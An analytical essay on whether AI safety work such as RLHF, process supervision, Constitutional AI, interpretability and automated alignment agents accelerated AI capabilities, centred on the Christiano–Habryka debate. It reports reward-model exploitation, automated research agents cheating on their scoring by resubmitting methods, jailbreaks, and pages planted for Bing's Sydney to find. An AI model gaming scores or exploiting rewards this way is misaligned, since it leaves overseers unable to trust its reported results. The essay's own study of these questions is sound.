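In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained GPT-3 to do what users ask. They called the result InstructGPT. In the first step, called supervised fine-tuning, they trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that about 40 contractors had written to some 13,000 prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers.

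Next, the contractors compared the model's own answers. They ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. The researchers used the pairs to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. The gap between two scores predicts which answer people will choose:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

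When two answers have equal scores, the predicted split is even. When one answer scores a point higher, people are predicted to choose it 73% of the time, and when it scores two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible. The fit can't be perfect, because the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

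Finally, the language model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody had to read these answers, so a limited number of human judgments could guide a lot of training. The danger is that the language model learns to exploit mistakes in the reward model. To discourage this, the researchers subtracted a penalty when the model moved away from its supervised version:

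reward = score − β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely as before loses 2.3β points.

### From Atari games to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about this approach in 2015 and began working on it full time at OpenAI in 2017. He considered using computer-generated judgments, but his manager Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to compare one- to two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

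The researchers did the project partly for safety reasons, citing concerns that AI systems might pursue objectives that differ from human values. They also had a practical reason, which was to use reinforcement learning on tasks where nobody can write down a formula for success, such as scrambling an egg.

Christiano tried the method on a language model in mid-2017, but the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, then built a larger team. He wanted to start with RLHF and move on to debate, a proposed alignment method in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

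That team published its first results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). They trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages in a chosen style. After the model was trained on 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. The method worked less well on summaries, where the models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source.

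A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported a much stronger result. People preferred summaries of Reddit posts by the researchers' model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (weights), to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times its size, the figure was 43%. The researchers said they were motivated partly by longer-term worries about misaligned AI.

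Ryan Lowe then led the effort to put the method into production, and Jan Leike took over Christiano's team when Christiano left at the start of 2021. A year later, OpenAI made InstructGPT, which was based on its alignment team's research, the default for developers who used its models. OpenAI described this as the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product.

ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI trained it with InstructGPT's methods and added conversations in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant. Christiano believed that a team under John Schulman built it, and described Schulman as a reinforcement learning researcher who wanted to make useful things. Habryka thought Schulman also had safety motives. Safety was an explicit reason for the work from 2017 to InstructGPT. It is less clear how far safety motivated ChatGPT, and offering it free to the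 public was a product decision.

### What InstructGPT shows about capability

In InstructGPT's best-known result, contractors preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of how to follow instructions, so part of GPT-3's disadvantage was that it needed careful prompting.

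If this were a hundredfold gain in efficiency, training on human feedback would have greatly accelerated AI. A gain that large would normally take more than four years at the rate of algorithmic progress estimated by Ho and colleagues.

The comparison measured only which answers people liked on the kinds of request that OpenAI's customers sent, so it does not support that reading. More than half of those requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. RLHF at first made the models worse on several standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these declines by mixing some of the original pre-training back in, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on some tests.

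The small InstructGPT model still lacked much of the larger models' ability on at least one task. In a small experiment, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could remove offensive words from a sentence by following written feedback. An InstructGPT model with about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the largest InstructGPT and 38.5% for the largest GPT-3.

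RLHF made the models more useful with little extra computing. Training the largest InstructGPT with it took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 that OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of work at a million billion calculations a second.) Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing in alignment was then more cost-effective than training larger models. This supports the critics' claim that safety work helps to sell AI. How much RLHF sped up AI depends on what the extra sales and attention led to.

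### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Habryka and Christiano argued about this in early 2023, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano had written that RLHF was not very important to AI companies' profits and that imitation learning (training on example answers) worked nearly as well. Habryka found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He guessed that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, largely by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect.

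Christiano first called the $10 billion unreasonable because he thought it meant investment in a much smaller industry. Habryka explained that he estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. About $100 billion of that went to new companies and organisations, and established companies such as Google and Microsoft spent the rest internally. The $10 billion would therefore be an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano said he could probably accept.

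He guessed that a rise of that size in total investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) one to two weeks sooner. If the extra money came in only one year, he expected it to speed up AGI's arrival by less than a week. He did not show a calculation, but said the answer depended on how fast investment was already growing, how quickly returns diminished and how much progress relied on skilled people.

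A simple model gives a similar answer. Suppose AI investment doubles every year. A lasting increase of 2% then puts investment 10 days ahead of where it would have been, and an increase of 5% puts it 26 days ahead. AI progress also depends on people and ideas, so suppose it moves ahead by only half as many days as investment. AGI then arrives 5 to 13 days early. Both the growth rate and the factor of one half are assumptions. The effect would be larger if investment grew more slowly. With growth of 50% a year, the same increases would bring AGI forward by 9 to 22 days.

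Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AI progress by 1 to 4 weeks, counting its other effects as well as the extra money. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted was more directly aimed at AGI than most AI investment, and guessed that each dollar therefore counted for three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's estimate for the money alone, 1 to 2 weeks, by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka went higher because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race far more.

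After reports that ChatGPT had become the fastest-growing consumer product in history, he raised his estimate of its impact by another 50%. If that increase applies to his estimate in weeks as well as the one in dollars, his range becomes 12 to 24 weeks.

Another commenter doubted the investment figures. He calculated that if four large technology companies each invested $50 billion, each would have to hire about 55,000 people, which seemed impossible in a year. He suggested $50 billion for the major companies combined. With Habryka's $100 billion for new organisations, the total would be $150 billion, and an extra $10 billion would increase it by nearly 7%. A lower estimate of total investment makes ChatGPT's effect look larger, unless the $10 billion estimate is also too high.

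These figures leave out anything ChatGPT did to slow AI down. Habryka worried that having Microsoft and Google in the race would make regulation harder. Someone replied that large companies might welcome rules that hurt smaller competitors, and that sudden breakthroughs could alarm the public into supporting limits. Neither estimated these effects in weeks.

### A release, a technique and one person's work

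In a footnote he later added to his post, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days. He also guessed that he was among the 100 people who had sped up AI most, but not among the top 10.

He and Habryka imagined removing different things from history, so his estimate of a few days doesn't conflict with Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks.

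| What would have been missing | Christiano's estimate | Habryka's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF as a way to train ChatGPT | Little, since supervised training would have had a very similar effect | At least half of ChatGPT's effect, so at least 4–8 weeks |
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days | None given |

The release matters least for judging safety teams, since management could have released a chatbot trained another way or kept an RLHF-trained one private. The estimate of a few days for Christiano's work also includes his part in OpenAI's early language models, so his share of the speedup from RLHF alone should be smaller.

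The middle row comes closest to measuring a safety team's effect. Neither man gave a full estimate for it, but their views imply a range. If "little" means a tenth, Christiano's lowest figure for the release gives less than a day for RLHF, while half of Habryka's highest figure gives eight weeks. The top of this range is 80 times the bottom, because the figures for the release differ by a factor of 16 and those for RLHF's share of it differ by a factor of 5.

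Even this assumes that, without the safety team, OpenAI would not have had RLHF when it built ChatGPT. If another team would have developed it by then, the safety team had little or no effect on the release.

### Whether supervised training would have done as well

Habryka's first argument, that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, was wrong. ChatGPT came from GPT-3.5, a newer series that OpenAI had trained on a mixture of text and code (AIwire, 2022). Christiano said capabilities had improved significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

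A fairer comparison is between two GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, the second of which came out only days before ChatGPT. Commenters who had read OpenAI's documentation said the company trained the first by supervised fine-tuning and the second with RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests that suggested text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement. A commenter who had worked with these models most days for a year said the big step was from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, and that the later gain was much less clear.

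Other users disagreed. One had run several small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, checking whether its conversation could pass for a person's, and was unimpressed. He thought ChatGPT was much better on the day it came out. These are personal impressions, and OpenAI may have changed more than the training method between the two versions.

The commenters said that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 partly on the model's own answers, keeping those that human reviewers rated highest. This is technically supervised training, but like RLHF, it relies on people judging a model's output. If RLHF research made OpenAI better at collecting such judgments, its safety researchers may deserve some credit for text-davinci-002 as well, which would weaken Christiano's case.

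InstructGPT is a more controlled test, because its supervised and RLHF versions started from the same GPT-3. Contractors preferred the RLHF version about 73% of the time. This is evidence against the claim that imitation works nearly as well, at least with the example answers OpenAI had in 2022. Better examples might have narrowed the gap. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, for instance, had a model revise its answers in response to written comments, then used the best revisions as examples for supervised training.

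In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine that seemed to provide another test. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. On that basis, Habryka called Sydney "economically unviable" and said it showed what happened to a product without RLHF.

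A commenter blamed poor training instead. Sydney often repeated itself, but text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had gone through RLHF. Habryka accepted that bad data was a plausible explanation, but he offered to bet that Sydney would keep failing far worse than ChatGPT did if Microsoft tried to fix it with supervised training alone.

Sydney is weak evidence about RLHF, since nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it. It could also search the web, and users planted pages for it to find, an attack the original ChatGPT did not face. But the episode suggested why average quality might be the wrong measure. One commenter thought RLHF improved good answers only modestly and helped more with avoiding bad ones. A company that fears embarrassing headlines cares a lot about its chatbot's worst answers, so a technique that barely changes the typical answer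 can still determine whether a product launches.

Christiano emphasised other reasons for ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had designed it for ordinary users and made it easy to try, and few people had noticed how far language models had come. A free chatbot trained only on examples would have shared all these advantages. The evidence from InstructGPT suggests that it would have been a worse product, but doesn't show how much less attention it would have attracted.

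### Whether others would have built RLHF soon

Christiano thought somebody was certain to develop RLHF eventually. Habryka replied that ChatGPT had appeared a year and a half after GPT-3, and that no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system in that time. (He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.) The gap was actually almost two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

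The research record supports Christiano's view of the idea itself. Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings and rankings, going back to at least 2011, and presented their main contribution as scaling it up to modern neural networks. Ziegler and colleagues noted that Böhm and colleagues had independently trained a summarising model in much the same way in 2019. Other researchers had applied human preferences to dialogue.

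Other labs lacked a large general-purpose model trained with RLHF. Their researchers were trying to make models follow instructions through supervised training on collections of existing language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on two of these collections, FLAN and T0, and contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of either version almost 80% of the time. Competitors had therefore identified the problem but had a less effective solution. Since RLHF needed only about 40 contractors and a small amount of extra computing, a well-funded lab could have switched to it quickly once its value was clear.

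Habryka said it would be stronger evidence if RLHF teams had formed at organisations outside Christiano's influence. Later adoption can't settle this, because other companies took up RLHF after seeing ChatGPT succeed with it.

He also pointed out that RLHF researchers had told him their work mattered because it might not happen otherwise, while playing down its role in selling AI. If the work would not have happened otherwise, they were responsible for its commercial effects too.

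Christiano answered that his team did the work before it mattered commercially, and that others would have done it once it did. If so, early safety work can be valuable without speeding up products by the same amount. As an example with invented dates, suppose safety researchers developed RLHF in 2019, companies first had a profitable use for it in 2022, and someone else would have developed it six months after that. Safety researchers would have the technique three and a half years earlier, but companies would profit from it only six months earlier.

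Christiano admitted that these extra years had been less useful than he hoped. He had expected methods that build on RLHF, such as debate, to start working on fairly small models. They turned out to need models roughly 100 times larger, so his team could have spent some of that time on other approaches.

### Dividing the credit

Christiano's objection that Habryka was assigning more credit than there was in total was wrong, because the effects of independent causes combine through their squares, so the separate effects can sum to more than the total. Habryka had already tried to show that his figure fitted within the total. He guessed that AI investment varied by about half, or $100 billion to $250 billion, from one year to another, and that successful products explained half of this variation. Products therefore accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion, of which ChatGPT's $10 billion was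 8% to 20%.

Variance, the standard statistical measure of variation, is based on squared effects, which makes his claim more modest. If products typically move investment by $50 billion, one that moves it by $10 billion accounts for (10/50)², or 4%, of the variance. If they typically move it by $125 billion, the share is 0.6%. ChatGPT could easily have moved investment by $10 billion, although this does not show that it did.

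Credit is harder to divide among the parts of ChatGPT because they depended on one another. Habryka could credit RLHF with more than half of ChatGPT's impact, someone else could credit the free chat window with more than half, and both could be right. Adding up such estimates for every team at OpenAI would count much of the same progress several times.

Christiano suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. He expected that without ChatGPT, the public would have noticed the progress in AI by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. On this view, ChatGPT brought investment forward by at most 15 weeks, and AI itself by less, because progress depends on more than money. His range of one to four weeks is well below that limit.

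Habryka's estimate that ChatGPT brought AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks requires ChatGPT to have drawn in money or competitors that GPT-4 alone would not have attracted. That is possible, since Google might have reacted less strongly to an improved model than to a product that seemed to threaten its search engine. But the estimate also requires a lasting change in the race, and the comments contain little evidence of one beyond ChatGPT's extraordinary growth. Christiano's range for the effect of the release therefore looks more plausible, although he seems to underestimate how much RLHF contributed to the release, given the InstructGPT results.

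If RLHF accounted for a quarter to a half of a one-to-four-week delay, it brought AI forward by two days to two weeks. This estimate doesn't allow for the chance that someone else would have developed it eventually.

### RLHF in 2026

RLHF is now a routine part of post-training. Companies use it, or similar methods in which AI models do some of the judging, to make chatbots follow instructions, adopt a suitable tone and refuse certain requests. Christiano wrote in 2023 that RLHF would become more important over time, but that it would also become more certain that somebody would do it. Because so many companies now use RLHF, one safety team's refinements should advance the frontier less than the original work did.

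In the reinforcement learning behind recent gains in coding and mathematics, rewards mostly come from programs that check whether code passes its tests or an answer is correct, so nobody has to model what people prefer. This training makes models better at solving hard problems, whereas InstructGPT's training on human feedback mainly made existing abilities easier to use.

Researchers were already using reinforcement learning with automatic rewards before RLHF was applied to language models. Ziegler and colleagues listed examples from 2015 onwards, in which researchers trained translation and summarising systems with scores that a computer could calculate. RLHF may still have given OpenAI useful experience, because both methods use reinforcement learning to make a language model's successful answers more likely. OpenAI's safety researchers also had to build much of the infrastructure for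 this kind of training.

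## Other safety techniques that made models more capable or useful

If safety work other than RLHF has also made models more capable, the critics' case depends less on how much credit OpenAI's safety researchers deserve for ChatGPT. The four plausible candidates are feedback on the steps of a model's reasoning, feedback from AI instead of people, interpretability, and tests for dangerous capabilities.

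### Feedback on each step of reasoning

A model can make a mistake halfway through a maths problem and still get the right answer. Outcome supervision scores only the final answer, so it rewards the bad reasoning too, while process supervision scores every step. Safety researchers had reason to prefer process supervision, since it encourages reasoning that people can follow and gives a model less chance to learn tricks that merely produce a good-looking result.

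*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared the two methods at OpenAI. The researchers had a version of GPT-4 write step-by-step solutions to problems from MATH, a difficult mathematics benchmark. Contractors marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers then trained a reward model to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. Five steps at 95% each give a score of 77%. If one step falls to 30%, the score drops to 24%.

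The researchers tested the reward model by having GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem and keeping the one with the highest score. This gave the right answer to 78.2% of 500 problems held back from training. On more than 220 questions from recent science and maths exams, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different data, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

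Researchers call the performance a model loses to a safety method an alignment tax, or safety tax. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, because the method they considered safer also got better results, but they said they did not know whether this would hold outside mathematics. A 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues had found no difference in final accuracy on easier, school-level problems. The Lightman experiment also improved only the choice between solutions, and the model that wrote them got no better at maths.

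Only some of the people behind this work were safety staff. Jan Leike, who had taken over Christiano's alignment team, co-wrote the 2023 paper, but so did Karl Cobbe, who had published work in 2021 on checking models' maths answers. Geoffrey Irving, who had built up OpenAI's RLHF team, co-wrote the 2022 study.

Process supervision probably did not lead to today's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their training mostly rewards correct final answers, which is outcome supervision. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 reasoning model listed step-level reward models among the approaches that had not worked. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) likewise reports that earlier attempts to train models on step-by-step scores tended to fail, though it proposes a version that works.

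*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) suggests one reason is that a model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, as in RLHF. That matters less when the reward model is used only to choose between finished solutions.

OpenAI has said little about how it trained o1, its first reasoning model, but it listed Lightman, Kosaraju and Cobbe among the foundational contributors. Their experience with process supervision may have helped even if the method itself did not. Researchers outside OpenAI still use the labels OpenAI published. *LeanPRM* (2026) trained a comparison model on them, while its own labels came partly from software that checks formal proofs. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) combines step-level scores with a reward for the final answer. Process supervision clearly raised maths scores in 2023, but the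 bigger gains since then came largely from rewarding final answers, the approach safety researchers had warned about.

### Feedback from AI instead of people

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described how Anthropic replaced some of the human judges in RLHF with a model and a short list of written principles.

In the method's first stage, a model answers a request designed to provoke something harmful, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then ask it to criticise its answer according to one of 16 principles and then rewrite the answer. They train a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this new model writes pairs of answers, and another model judges which answer in each pair better fits a principle. The researchers train a reward model on those judgments, and the rest of the process is the same as in RLHF.

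An AI model made all 182,831 comparisons about harm, while people made the 135,296 about helpfulness. At two minutes per comparison, people would need about 6,100 hours to label the harm data, or about a month for a team of 40 contractors like the one that labelled data for InstructGPT. AI labelling matters more when a lab wants to change its rules, because the lab can edit the principles and generate new labels without hiring anyone. Bai and colleagues said they developed the method partly to iterate faster.

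The method also made the assistant more useful. Anthropic's earlier model often refused to discuss controversial subjects because raters had rewarded evasiveness. The new model almost never gave evasive answers, and crowdworkers found it less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. It didn't learn to solve harder problems, and too much training made it preachy, but customers would presumably prefer an explanation to a stock refusal.

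The larger spillover came from using AI feedback for purposes other than avoiding harm. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) found that AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback for summarising text, helpful conversation and avoiding harm. It even improved on a supervised model when the judge was an exact copy of the model being trained. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the lower cost of AI feedback let people experiment who previously couldn't afford to. It also predicts that larger projects will eventually need some human feedback. A statistical review, also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), warns that biases in the AI judge can carry over into training.

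The case for calling Constitutional AI a safety invention is stronger than it is for process supervision. Anthropic's researchers wanted to supervise systems that might become too capable for people to judge unaided, and Lee and colleagues credit them with introducing reinforcement learning from AI feedback. But Dario Amodei and other company leaders were among the authors, so it wasn't the work of an isolated safety team. And once language models could judge text reliably, any lab that paid a lot for human labelling had a reason to try AI feedback.

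### Interpretability

The best-known example of interpretability helping capability research involves induction heads, which Anthropic researchers described in 2022. These are parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. If "Marie Curie" appears early in a text, they make the model more likely to predict "Curie" after the next "Marie".

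Later that year, researchers based mainly at Stanford wanted an alternative to attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer connect distant words, that needed less computation. They found that existing alternatives did badly on a toy task named after induction heads, so they designed a new architecture, H3, that could do it. Its 2023 successor, Hyena, also drew on similar toy tasks, and its designers reported that it matched a transformer's quality with 20% less training computation on passages of about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

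It is fair to say that interpretability inspired these designs, although the H3 researchers also relied on an older test of memory. The effect on the frontier was probably small, because the leading models of the next few years were still transformers. Still, the example shows that a lab's published safety research can help capability researchers elsewhere.

More recent uses mostly concern models' behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found patterns of activity inside models that accompany traits such as flattery or making things up, and used them to predict which training data would strengthen those traits. Removing such data might make a product more reliable, but that is very different from making training cheaper.

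In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to invent training methods that would make small models safer. Against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, the agents combined ordinary safety training with edits to a "refusal direction", a pattern that interpretability researchers had linked to declining requests. This uses interpretability in training, but the purpose is to make a model refuse more reliably. Apart from H3 and Hyena, there is little evidence for Rogero's suggestion that interpretability could make models more efficient.

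### Tests that developers can train toward

Rogero warns, plausibly, that tests for dangerous capabilities give engineers a score to improve. A set of hacking exercises, for example, comes with tasks and an automatic way to score them, which is most of what a lab needs for reinforcement learning. Many of the skills tested, such as finding mistakes in unfamiliar code, are also commercially valuable.

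GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions designed to let researchers practise supervising AI that knows more than they do. AI companies later reported GPQA scores when launching models, as evidence of general ability. But the companies already had many other difficult exams to aim at, so GPQA may not have made their models improve any faster.

The evidence suggests that models' weapons-related knowledge does not come from deliberate training. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and found that more capable models consistently knew more of this material. A model that learns more biology in general also learns more dangerous biology, so this can happen without anyone training for WMDP. Models that know less get better scores on the test, so training for a good score would remove knowledge.

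### How closely safety tests track capability

Ren and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wanted to know whether safety tests measure anything different from general ability. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, put the benchmarks on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score.

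They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and −100% would mean that one was the reverse of the other. In every test below, a higher score means a safer model.

| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for oversight research | 88.8% |
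| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
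| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

The average correlation between two ordinary capability benchmarks was 67.5%, so the first five tests in the table were more closely correlated with general capability than capability benchmarks usually were with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. A company can therefore train a larger model, report a higher score on one of these tests and call it progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues named "safetywashing".

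These correlations don't prove that safety research makes models more capable, because greater capability could easily be what raises the safety scores. A model trained with ten times as much computing power and no safety work will probably still do better on TruthfulQA because it knows more. The safety scores correlated with training computation almost as strongly as with capability, which fits this explanation. Some of the best models without chat training even beat many chat models on MT-Bench, which tests the kind of conversation that chat training is meant to improve.

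A low correlation does not rule out a spillover either, because the study compared finished models and did not test the effect of applying a safety technique to one of them. Constitutional AI, for example, was meant to reduce harm, but the same technique also helped with summarising text.

Ren and colleagues say people often treat work as safety research because a safety team produced it, even when the same paper with different authors would count as capability research. They argue that much "scalable oversight" research had become a way of improving maths performance. If they are right, some apparent spillovers from safety research were capability research, which makes spillovers harder to count.

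### Methods that make models worse

To measure how a safety technique affects capability, researchers need to apply it to one model and compare that model with an otherwise similar one. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They filled about 1% of the pre-training text with invented articles, stories and papers about AI systems behaving well. They then gave the models scenarios with a choice between a safe action and a harmful but tempting one.

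Adding the documents reduced how often the model chose the harmful action from 45% to 9%. It also lowered average performance across seven capability benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points. Adding them only in the last tenth of the base model's training gave most of the benefit, so a lab could try the method without training a new base model from scratch.

A tax of this size slows the frontier only if leading labs accept it. Lightman and colleagues expected labs to resist safety methods that weaken their models, because of the pressure to release the most capable one. This also skews the evidence on spillovers, since labs are quicker to adopt safety techniques that improve their products, and the famous techniques are therefore likely to be the ones that helped. Suppose two of ten methods make models better, eight make them slightly worse, and labs adopt only the first two. Anyone who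 looked only at finished products would conclude that safety research always improves capability, even though most of the methods reduced it.

### AI agents that do alignment research

AI agents can now try out many such methods quickly. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that adjusts a model to fix safety failures with little human help. In the August study, Chen and colleagues, who worked with Anthropic, assigned each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to one of ten problems, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks.

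Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour, and received a score. It shared the result with the other four agents and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

score = (new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% on a test has closed half of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the results of several tests using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it brought no improvement on any one of the tests. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

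The agents found methods that reduced all ten problems, and most of the gains carried over to larger models. For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose methods. They covered seven of the problems, and on each one the agents' best method beat theirs. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the people closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training hardware, and the people were paid $150 an hour.

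The comparison favours the agents because people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could learn from each attempt, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

Little in this process is specific to alignment. A lab could replace the deception tests with programming problems and keep the agents, the shared results and the repeated experiments. The process might work better for capability research, since Chen and colleagues point out that feedback is easier to get there. Serious alignment failures may only appear after an AI has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies compare how fast automation is progressing in safety and in capability research.

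In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a problem even closer to capability research. The agents did better than human researchers. The safety motive is scalable oversight, but a good solution would also help a lab train models on tasks where it can't reliably check the answers.

Still, safety teams did not introduce labs to the idea of automating research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) noted that frontier models were already helping to develop their successors, and asked whether they could help as much with alignment research. If capability teams already have similar agents, the safety teams' agents add little to what capability teams can do.

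Automated alignment could speed up AI progress more directly by getting models ready for release sooner. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8, which reached an alignment score of 65%. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The test covered only the same ten problems, so it does not show that a lab could replace the rest of its alignment work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks that are difficult to check, agents could produce convincing research with serious errors that nobody notices. Such research would make a lab confident enough to release a model sooner without making the model safer.

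### What makes a spillover likely

A useful test is whether a developer with no interest in safety would pay for the technique. AI feedback passes easily because it makes it cheaper to train a model toward almost any preference, and automated research agents pass for the same reason. Training on documents about well-behaved AI mostly fails the test because the documents take up space in the training data and slightly lower benchmark scores, although a customer might pay for a model that is less likely to deceive.

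Safety techniques that improve a general step in training are more likely to make models more capable or useful than those that change one behaviour. A better way to judge answers can improve a model's maths, programming and conversation, while a better way to refuse questions about weapons improves little else. Safety researchers who work on supervising very capable AI are therefore more likely to speed up AI progress than those who work on safeguards, even if both have the same aim.

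The size of the spillover also depends on what other methods developers have. Process supervision helped when the alternative was a weaker way of choosing between solutions, but it helped less once labs could train models directly on correct answers. AI feedback could help more, because written answers rarely have a correct version that a program can check.

Publication spreads these gains beyond the lab that made them. OpenAI released its 800,000 step-level labels, and Chen and colleagues released the code for their agents. An unpublished technique helps only the lab that developed it until someone who knows it moves to another lab.

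## Whether a safety reputation brings in researchers, investors and customers

Safety work could speed up AI progress even if it never produced a useful technique. A visible safety team may give a lab a good reputation, which attracts capability researchers, investors and business customers. The lab can then use the extra staff and money to build stronger models sooner.

The effect gets smaller at each step. Suppose half of a lab's good reputation comes from its safety team, a fifth of its capability researchers joined because of that reputation, and a quarter of those would otherwise have worked outside frontier AI. The safety team has then brought 2.5% of the lab's capability researchers into frontier AI. These fractions are invented, and evidence on the real ones is limited. Most of it concerns Anthropic, which has promoted itself as the careful lab since 2021 and had to disclose a lot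 about its business before it went public in November 2026.

### Why researchers join

To list in the United States, Anthropic filed a prospectus describing its business and the risks to investors. In it, the founders present devotion to the company's mission as a competitive strength that helps attract talented staff, according to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. They also list drifting from the mission as a risk to the business. That warning carries some weight because companies are legally liable for the risks they describe in a prospectus, as The State of AI points out. But the mission includes curing diseases as well as avoiding catastrophe, so safety does not account for all of its appeal.

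A reputation for safety probably mattered a great deal to Anthropic at the start. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community and that the company had a safety team before a product.

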